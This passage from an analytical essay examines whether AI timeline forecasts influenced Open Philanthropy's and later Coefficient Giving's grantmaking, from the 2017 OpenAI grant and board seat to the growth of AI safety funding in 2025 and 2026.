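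Later statements deserve more weight when they are specific enough to check, or when they are awkward for the speaker. A researcher who says nobody acted on her report is more believable than one who says hers influenced millions of dollars in funding.

A forecast's accuracy isn't evidence for or against its influence, because a funder has to act before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Open Philanthropy's budget could have depended on how reliable Cotra's forecast seemed at the time, but not on how reliable it looks now. In the example above, only a result of 1% changes the funder's choice. If transformative AI then arrived within 20 years, the report would have had its greatest influence by leading the funder to turn down a programme worth 100.

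## Whether the 2017 OpenAI grant depended on a timeline estimate

When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, it published several reasons for the size of the grant. One was that OpenAI would matter a great deal if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Most of the others did not concern timing. Some critics suspected that personal friendships explained more than any of the published reasons.

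### How the grant came about

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, which a grantee can spend as it sees fit, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other board member would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research (work on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), closer study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

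Karnofsky and Tuna gave final approval to grants at the time, according to Karnofsky's remarks in the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). He also said that Open Philanthropy had recommended a little over $100 million in grants in 2016, apart from gifts to GiveWell's top charities. OpenAI would therefore receive almost a tenth of that amount each year.

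The grant was still a large part of the AI programme two years later. By early 2019 Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to the cause, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, and more than a quarter of that was for OpenAI. Only the $55 million for the new Georgetown centre was larger.

### The published argument

Open Philanthropy expected its money to do some good at OpenAI, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Its argument had four steps:

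1. A few laboratories outside universities and government are trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. They will probably be essential to reducing the risks, because they can give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable, and help shape policy if transformative AI looks close.
2. OpenAI and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, fit this description best.
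3. OpenAI's leaders share Open Philanthropy's values but start from different assumptions, so the two can learn from each other. Both are in San Francisco, and some of their staff already know one another.
4. Working closely with OpenAI should therefore lead to more safety research, there and elsewhere, and teach Open Philanthropy about the field.

None of this requires a particular date.

Timing mattered more in Open Philanthropy's explanation of why the grant was so much bigger than its others in the field. It said it would invest a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact. It thought the cause would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner". It also thought OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important in that case, with far more influence than organisations that only work on reducing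 risks. A say in OpenAI's decisions would therefore be most valuable if transformative AI came early.

Open Philanthropy gave no probability for this, but the phrase "sooner than expected" suggests that it considered 20 years early, which fits the 2016 estimate of at least 10%.

Another of its reasons was almost an argument against forecasting. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to predict or plan for anything more than ten years away. It thought that being close to OpenAI would help it react to many possible futures, whereas a particular line of research might suit only one. It was also comfortable giving OpenAI this much because OpenAI had plenty of other funding.

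These reasons are good evidence because Open Philanthropy published them at the time of the grant. But it warned that explaining its full thinking on the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". The person who investigated the grant reviewed the page but didn't write it, and OpenAI's staff saw it before publication. Because the page is a public explanation rather than an internal memo, it may not show whether anyone raised the amount because transformative AI might come soon.

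### How much the probability mattered

The part of the argument about size fails if transformative AI has practically no chance of arriving within 20 years, because board seats are temporary. If transformative AI were 80 years away, OpenAI might no longer exist when it arrived, and Karnofsky certainly wouldn't still be on the board. Long timelines therefore remove most of the value of a board seat, though a fellowship for PhD students can still be useful.

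But the argument doesn't depend on a precise figure. Suppose that if transformative AI comes within 20 years, OpenAI has a 50% chance of being decisive, and that if it is, Karnofsky's seat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Both numbers are made up. The table shows how much damage the catastrophe would have to do for $30 million to be well spent, ignoring any benefit if transformative AI comes later.

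| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Chance that the seat prevents a catastrophe | Damage at which the grant breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 200,000 | $6 trillion |
| 8% | 1 in 25,000 | $750 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | $600 billion |
| 15% | about 1 in 13,000 | $400 billion |

The last three rows use Davidson's central estimate, Karnofsky's minimum and the top of Cotra's range. Someone who fears a civilisation-scale catastrophe would value preventing it at far more than any of the amounts in those rows, so neither later estimate would have changed the decision. The made-up numbers matter much more than the timeline estimates. If the seat had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping, every amount in the last column would be ten times as large.

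Such a funder might find even the 1% row acceptable, but a grant that breaks even can still do less good than another use of the money. At 1%, Open Philanthropy might well have done more good by spending the $30 million on training researchers, which would also help if transformative AI came late.

The table also leaves out the possibility that the grant could do harm. Any harm from making OpenAI more dangerous would also be greatest if transformative AI came soon. Open Philanthropy could use a timeline estimate to judge how much was at stake at OpenAI, but not whether its involvement would make things better or worse.

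### Access to industry

At the June 2017 event, someone in the audience asked Karnofsky whether he worried that OpenAI might contribute to a bad outcome. He called the grant "a big risky swing" and explained it without mentioning when transformative AI might arrive.

Karnofsky said that philanthropists knew how to build a field in universities, but that many of the best people and much of the prestige in AI were in industry, where Open Philanthropy "had no idea how to make a difference". It couldn't fund Google Brain, Google's own AI research group, but it could fund OpenAI. He wanted Open Philanthropy's views to help determine what kind of organisation OpenAI became. He had discussed the pros and cons at length with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

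He disagreed with people who saw safety research as racing against research that makes AI more powerful. He expected safety research to become easier as powerful AI got closer, and doubted the value of doing ten years of it before AI became any more capable. If he was right, a funder should want good relations with a leading laboratory when powerful AI is near, whether that is in 10 years or 40.

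Earlier in the same talk, Karnofsky described the ultimate goal of this work as reducing "some very small, very far off risks". He was speaking off the cuff, and a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years still means it is probably more than 20 years away. But the description is odd if he had just spent $30 million mainly because AI might come soon.

He was just as vague that winter, in a talk transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event December 4, 2017* (2018). He said that Open Philanthropy had "no idea when this might happen or if it will ever happen", but saw a decent chance of it within our lifetimes. It was still working out how reasonable even that belief was. So Open Philanthropy had committed the $30 million before thoroughly answering whether transformative AI had a decent chance of arriving within our lifetimes, a looser question than whether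 it would arrive within 20 years.

### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties matter to the argument because Open Philanthropy said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It didn't say which advisers, but at least two of them worked at one of those laboratories.

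Amodei had also taken part in the discussions behind the 2016 estimate, and he may have helped persuade Karnofsky that OpenAI would be important if transformative AI came soon. Friendship and short timelines are therefore hard to separate as explanations for the grant, since Karnofsky probably heard much of the case for short timelines from his friends.

In a comment on a blog post about the grant, Sarah Constantin wrote that from the outside it "looks like nepotism". She did not object to finding candidates through friends, but thought a funder should then judge them by impersonal criteria. Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of the organisations working on AI safety, and she pointed out that its list of leading laboratories left out Google Brain, Facebook's AI group and Baidu.

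Karnofsky could reply that he was choosing a partner, and that trust between the two organisations made a partnership more likely to work. This is fair, but a decision based on trust is very hard for outsiders to check. Even if Open Philanthropy had decided on timeline grounds to get close to some laboratory, it might still have chosen OpenAI over DeepMind because of friendship.

### Hoffman's criticism

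The most discussed criticism came from the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people had called the seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI was expected to have. Hoffman drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He thought that donors who later looked for a way to make AI safer would see the grant and assume that OpenAI was a good choice.

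A friend of Amodei's, writing as Aceso Under Glass, suggested other explanations. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a board seat for free, but charged for it to make it easier to refuse other organisations. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI when nobody else could absorb that much. She said she had made these explanations up and had no inside information. Hoffman replied that the second contradicted Open Philanthropy's statement that the benefits would come mainly from the partnership.

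Another commenter pointed out that donors had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI had received. Later figures supported this objection. OpenAI said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). If those figures include Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it supplied more than a fifth of the total.

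Hoffman also replied that if the money mattered to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the risk. In a longer post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI would push DeepMind into an arms race and, by publishing its results, help less careful groups catch up. He thought it more likely that neither laboratory was on the way to superhuman AI, in which case OpenAI would merely draw attention and talent away from groups such as MIRI.

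Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who had once shared a house with Hoffman, replied in a personal capacity. He agreed that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the time. But he thought that a sufficiently well-intentioned new laboratory was nearly as likely to improve coordination between laboratories as to harm it, and that OpenAI's openness had not yet affected alignment much.

Hardly any of this was about when transformative AI would come. One exception was Jeffrey Ladish's comment defending the grant under the same post. He thought it wise to have people close to the safety field guiding a leading laboratory because timelines were so uncertain. Open Philanthropy had made much the same argument about unpredictable futures.

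Constantin was the other exception. She expected strong AI to be a long way off, so she thought there was time for slow, fundamental work on controlling AI that far exceeds human abilities. She feared the grant would convince technical people that the easier problems Christiano worked on at OpenAI were the whole of AI safety. Her objection depended mostly on what kind of AI she expected, but it shows how a funder with longer timelines could have preferred to fund other work instead of OpenAI.

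### What happened to the seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year grant. It wanted to know whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two organizations still agreed about the risks. It would decide on renewal based on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. It did not plan to review whether transformative AI still had a reasonable chance of arriving within 20 years.

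OpenAI began to change almost immediately. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that by the summer it and Musk had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. In June, Karnofsky was still describing its founders as willing to put profit opportunities aside. Next to billions of dollars, $10 million a year would buy Open Philanthropy much less influence, so it would have to rely on the board seat and personal relationships.

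The three years ended in 2020. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the thorough review, so outsiders don't know how it answered its own questions or how seriously it considered renewing the grant.

According to Loeber's personal blog post *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky stayed on the board until autumn 2021. He left because of a possible conflict of interest, since Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to succeed him, which is plausible but unproven.

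People close to the decision have said little about what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz wrote in an online comment that it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. He described Karnofsky as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Karnofsky said in a later interview that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage, and that he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents. Neither man named an OpenAI decision that the seat had changed.

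After rereading messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz concluded that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its next fundraising round and created its for-profit company earlier than it did. It created that company in 2019. Moskovitz supplied the money and has an obvious interest in concluding that it didn't speed up a dangerous technology, but his account fits OpenAI's view in 2017 that it needed billions.

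Toner's experience suggests that even a determined board member had limited influence. In an interview quoted in *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, she said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. Her main example was that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. That happened after Karnofsky left the board, so his own time on it may have gone better.

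### What Open Philanthropy might have done without the estimate

The 2016 estimate probably influenced the grant in two ways. Open Philanthropy cited the possible early arrival of advanced AI as a reason for the grant's size. It also based its case for the grant on the high priority it gave to AI risk, which depended partly on the estimate.

If Karnofsky had thought transformative AI within 20 years was very unlikely, OpenAI would still have asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy would probably still have been funding AI work, and it might well have paid for the research. It seems less likely that it would have offered $30 million and sent its executive director to OpenAI every week. The timeline estimate therefore probably made the grant larger and closer to a partnership, although access to industry and Karnofsky's friendships might have led to a similar grant without it.

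The later reports could at most have influenced whether Open Philanthropy renewed the grant. The grant's three years ended before Cotra or Davidson published, but colleagues could have discussed Cotra's early results with her. If those results were close to her later estimate, they gave Open Philanthropy little reason not to renew. Open Philanthropy was more likely to decide against renewal if it learned that OpenAI's leaders would not listen to their board, or that OpenAI needed far more money than a foundation could give.

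## What changed in AI grantmaking after the reports

Open Philanthropy's total giving roughly tripled in the three years after Carlsmith and Cotra released their reports, but AI's share of it does not seem to have risen. AI grants grew rapidly only in 2025 and 2026. By then the reports were about five years old, and staff attributed the growth to better research projects, newer AI systems and the prospect of more money from other donors.

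### Yearly totals

There seems to be no consistent yearly series of figures for the AI grants, so any table has to combine several sources. The best recent figures are the funder's own. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, covering technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving expects over $1 billion for 2026.

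Outsiders have made their own counts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online post that draws on the public grants database, gives a total of about $46 million for 2023. Manifund, a crowdfunding platform that often supports AI safety projects, counted $409 million for 2025.

Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported total giving of over $400 million for 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* put annual giving above $750 million. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reported over $1 billion for 2025, up by more than 50% from 2024, which implies about $670 million for 2024.

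| Year | AI grants, outside count | AI grants, funder's figure | Total giving | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | at least $33 million (three known grants) | – | – | – |
| 2018 | – | – | well over $100 million, without GiveWell's charities | – |
| 2019 | at least $55 million (one grant) | – | over $200 million | roughly a quarter |
| 2020 | – | – | over $200 million | – |
| 2021 | – | – | over $400 million | – |
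| 2022 | – | – | over $650 million | – |
| 2023 | $46 million | – | over $750 million | about 6% |
| 2024 | $64 million | $168 million | about $670 million | about 10% or 25% |
| 2025 | $409 million | $351 million | over $1 billion | about 41% or 35% |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion (expected) | – | – |

Multi-year grants distort these figures because they usually count in full in the year of the award. The 2017 figure includes all three years of OpenAI's grant. Spreading that year's three known grants over their terms would reduce their 2017 total from $33 million to about $11 million. Open Philanthropy also counted its five-year grant for the Georgetown centre in its review of 2018, although it made the grant in 2019.

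The average AI safety grant in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* is $1.67 million, but the median is about $257,000, so a few large grants can change a year's total substantially.

The other big problem is that some grants are published late or not at all. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a figure of $63.6 million for 2024, but the funder later gave one 2.6 times as high. Berger says the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. A reader's comment under *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a count of grants connected with effective altruism, suggests that the database was missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

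Sources also differ in which grants they count as AI grants. A separate team makes many of the grants for training and career support in AI safety, and an outsider may leave those out. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher than Coefficient Giving's, possibly because it includes grants that Coefficient Giving lists under other headings.

The gap from 2020 to 2022 matters most because those years came just after the reports. Cumulative figures give a rough idea of the spending in that period. By early 2019, Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to the cause. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, out of $2.8 billion for all causes, in a count that seems to end around 2023. The difference between the two AI totals is about $226 million, or $45 million a year over five years. Open Philanthropy gave at least $2.2 billion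 in those years, so about 10% went to AI.

If that is right, 2023 was an ordinary year for AI funding, at $46 million, while the rest of the organisation was growing fast. But the estimate is fragile. If the database was as incomplete for 2023 as it was for 2024, the true figure was about $120 million, or 16% of the total, which is still well below the 35% of 2025.

### What one would expect to see

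If Open Philanthropy funded AI because the stakes were high and there was useful work to do, its spending should have followed the supply of good projects and of staff to find them, with no unusual change in 2021.

If AI's rank depended on the 2016 estimate, one would also expect little change in 2021, because the reports did not change that estimate much. One would expect spending to rise later, once people at the organisation came to think that transformative AI was closer than the estimate implied.

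If the reports themselves influenced spending, AI's budget should have grown faster than the budgets for other causes from about 2021. The reports could have had this effect even though they confirmed what Karnofsky already thought. He had been holding back growth in total giving until he was more confident in his choice of causes, and confirmation could have persuaded him to increase it.

Open Philanthropy started spending more in 2021, but little of the increase can have gone to AI. According to Karnofsky and Berger, it announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million the year before. If its total giving in 2021 was just above $400 million, that left a little over $100 million for AI and five other programmes together. Karnofsky and Berger planned to double total giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025, and didn't give the timeline reports as a reason.

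Karnofsky had called this research crucial for deciding how to divide money between long-termist and near-termist giving. Yet in the first year after most of it was published, near-termist charities received the biggest increase.

This is fairly good evidence against a large early effect on spending, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The reports may have kept the AI budget from falling. They may also have led the organisation to save more for later long-termist grants, and those savings wouldn't appear in a list of grants.

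### Other reasons for the growth

Good Ventures was increasing its giving every few years regardless of what the researchers concluded. By 2024 it was nearing the pace its founders needed to spend down their fortune as planned, and by March 2026 it was eager to give even faster.

Biosecurity is a useful comparison because the AI timeline reports were not about it. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, a rise of 117%, while its AI grants rose by 109%. Its biosecurity grants for 2026 had already passed $150 million by early September. The comparison is imperfect, since better AI could help people design biological weapons and the same executive runs both programmes, but it suggests that much of the growth came from causes common to both.

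Giving to the poor grew as well. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes a 2026 gift about the size of everything GiveWell expected to grant that year. Coefficient Giving had also halved the threshold a grant must clear. The post infers that wealth from AI companies explains the new money. If so, progress in AI was making donors richer while also making transformative AI look closer, and the yearly totals can't show how much each effect contributed.

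Staffing also limited grantmaking. In early 2022 Open Philanthropy hoped to hire more than 100 people in four years, and it grew from about 110 people in early 2024 to nearly 150 a year later. But the AI programme still struggled to find senior people. It searched for an outside expert to run its technical grants, found nobody suitable, and in late 2024 gave the job to Peter Favaloro, who already worked there. In 2026 staff time was still the main limit on Coefficient Giving's work.

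Grantees also needed time to grow. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving says that the first MATS cohort had five fellows and that the programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. Even a funder that expected transformative AI very soon couldn't have spent much more on the project in 2019.

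The effect of GPT-3 is especially hard to separate from that of the reports, because both came out in 2020. Anyone at Open Philanthropy who became more worried about AI in 2021 might have been responding to Cotra's report or to what the model could do. The effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is easier to separate, but the outside count for 2023 shows no sign of a rapid response to it. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that longtermist grants from the funders it covers fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024.

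Other funders started and stopped giving in the same years. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That was a faster rate of giving than the database shows for Open Philanthropy in 2023. The fund closed in November 2022 when FTX went bankrupt, and some grantees may never have received their money.

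The collapse could have led Open Philanthropy to give more, because it left good projects without money, or to be more selective, because it had more applicants and the same budget. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five new grantmakers since the start of 2023, and several large ones followed. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026 and Longview Philanthropy to give $200 million, up from $60 million in 2025.

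Coefficient Giving has increased its giving even though it expects new donors, who normally make a cause less neglected. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and it wants them to be big enough to use the new money well when it arrives.

### What the staff said and did, 2021–2024

In the annual review for 2021, Karnofsky and Berger discussed AI grants and worldview investigations in separate sections and didn't connect them. The research team was no longer spending most of its time on when transformative AI would arrive and had moved on to what risks it might pose. Carlsmith, for example, was writing about the danger that AI systems might seek power. This shift could mean that Open Philanthropy considered the timeline question settled well enough to plan around.

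In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050, the date in her draft, to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 to about 35%, from 12–15% a year and a half earlier.

This revision is a better test of whether the research influenced funding than the original report, which roughly confirmed the 2016 estimate. In 2022 the organisation's leading forecaster more than doubled her probability for the year Karnofsky had used. If the AI budget had depended closely on these forecasts, it should have grown a lot in 2023 and 2024.

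Technical research on AI safety didn't get much more money. Open Philanthropy committed only about $50 million to it in 2024, and Berger wrote the following March that this spending had been too slow. His two main reasons were that the organisation had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants. It had also been slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more useful.

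Berger's account deserves some weight, since it is awkward for a funder to admit underspending on one of its main causes. None of his reasons was a belief that transformative AI was far away. A short timeline evidently wasn't enough to raise the budget while there was nobody to run the programme and little confidence in the work.

Cotra was the closest link between the timeline research and the grants. She wrote the best-known timeline report and for a time managed the technical AI safety grants, where she helped decide which researchers got money. She could have applied what she had learned without citing it in a memo, and an outsider can't tell how often she did. The spending that Berger called too slow was in the area she had managed.

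In 2024 she gave up that job to focus on tracking what AI systems could do and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Her view of timelines clearly affected how she spent her own time, and the immediate effect on grantmaking was the loss of an experienced person.

Karnofsky's own work also shifted toward AI. In June 2021 Berger became co-chief executive and took over global health and wellbeing, leaving Karnofsky with the long-termist grants. In 2023 Karnofsky took leave to explore working on AI safety directly, and in April 2024 he left the organisation. These moves show how important he thought AI was, but not that he raised the AI budget because of a forecast. By 2024 Karnofsky, who had made the 2016 estimate, no longer decided what to spend.

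### Paying for disagreement

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to find new arguments that could change its views on AI timelines and AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists $225,000 in prizes. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won as a team, and the other winners were Quintin Pope, David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates.

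Two years later, Berger and Oehlsen cited an essay contest as proof that they support people who disagree with them. They wrote that the top prize had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, for a paper that "strongly challenged our thinking at the time". But the institute is not on the 2023 list of winners. Berger and Oehlsen may have misremembered who won or had another contest in mind.

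Neither they nor the announcement of the winners mentions a grant or budget that changed because of an entry. Paying critics is still a sign of openness. The contest would be stronger evidence of influence if Open Philanthropy had said beforehand what an essay would have to show to persuade it to spend less on AI, or had reported afterwards how much the winning essays had changed its estimates.

The grants to Epoch, later called Epoch AI, have involved much more money. Epoch measures trends in machine learning, such as how much computation developers use, and tries to forecast where they lead. Open Philanthropy first supported it in June 2022 and later gave it $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI, using the name of Open Philanthropy's own research function. Open Philanthropy was now paying outsiders to do some of the work that Cotra and Davidson had done as employees.

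Epoch also received two larger general support grants, of $1.96 million and $6.92 million. A further $4.13 million over two years came in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support with $68 million over three years.

Coefficient Giving described the renewal as more than double its support over the previous four years. The four earlier grants total only $13.2 million, a fifth of the new amount, so there were probably others.

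When Berger, who runs the organisation, explained in 2026 why he had come to expect continued fast progress, he cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which showed "no sign of slowing". He also cited METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The grants to Epoch therefore helped to produce evidence that informed his view of timelines, though he did not trace any particular funding decision to it. A grantee may not feel free to report bad news to its funder, but Epoch publishes its data, so outsiders can check it.

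### Which grants, and how fast

Shorter timelines have most clearly affected how Coefficient Giving organises its work. Early in 2025 it set a goal of being able to respond faster if transformative AI turned out to be close. Claire Zabel, a long-serving staff member, then started a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrived within a few years. The other AI teams specialise by subject and still plan for a range of arrival dates.

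Most of the grants are therefore not bets on a short timeline. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving was still looking for work that would be useful "across many different futures", which is close to what Karnofsky had wanted in 2016. Berger also described a choice between giving more to existing grantees, which can use money at once, and helping to create new organisations, which takes a lot of staff time but may do more good later. He wrote that if he couldn't have both, he would rather have long-term growth than a big increase in 2026. Someone confident that transformative AI would arrive in a year or two would probably have chosen the big increase.

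The growth of technical safety research in 2025 also had more to do with funding opportunities than with AI timelines. Berger reported that grants for it rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year. Better AI systems had made safety experiments more productive, and the field was now short of money and people more than ideas. The team published a list of the research it wanted to fund, invited proposals and made more than 200 grants.

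It also simplified the approval process for those proposals. By September 2026 a typical grant needed the active agreement of only one person besides the staff member who had investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Urgency about AI explains some of this speed, but Coefficient Giving was also trying to decide faster in all its programmes, and quicker approvals let a small staff handle more grants.

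The grants got larger at the same time. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Together with Epoch's $68 million, these make up almost $300 million of the 2026 commitments. Much of that money will pay for work in later years, so actual spending rose less than the commitments in the table.

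### Looking back in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen placed the 2016 estimate near the start of their account of the early work. They wrote that the estimate rested partly on how fast the field was moving then, and said in a footnote that it "felt very bold at the time". They included methods for forecasting AI timelines among the work they found valuable, but in the body of the essay they didn't link any later forecast to a funding decision.

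The essay is a weak source for what caused the early grants. The first grants came before the estimate, and neither author decided to prioritise AI. Oehlsen joined in April 2021. Berger was there in 2016, but he worked mainly on other causes and was sceptical of AI as a cause. The estimate also looked good by 2025, which made it attractive to mention, and Berger had called it "very prescient" that March.

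A year later, Berger wrote that he had at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he had half expected progress to slow down, but it hadn't, and people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. So it was several more years of new AI systems, not Cotra's report, that persuaded the future head of the organisation to expect steady fast progress.

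In the same letter he reported that Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson had all left in 2025. He said that he and the organisation had benefited "a huge amount" from their work, but he didn't name a decision that it had changed. He also wanted researchers who could turn this kind of broad thinking into plans for grants, because a good theoretical paper is a long way from a funding plan. He was considering rebuilding a research team "to more effectively inform our grantmaking". This suggests that the earlier research had not always reached the people choosing grants, or had been too general to help them.

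The most direct statement that timelines affected spending came in September 2026, evidently written by Oehlsen, who had taken over the AI programme 18 months earlier. Her first reason for the urgency of Coefficient Giving's AI work was that transformative AI might arrive sooner than many experts had expected, perhaps within a few years. Her own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI, software agents that write code, the leading companies' revenue and her daily use of their products. She did not mention biological anchors or the track record of past technologies.

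In March Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. In August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Shorter timelines are a plausible part of the reason for the change in plans. But Oehlsen also expected a wave of new donors, and she thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.
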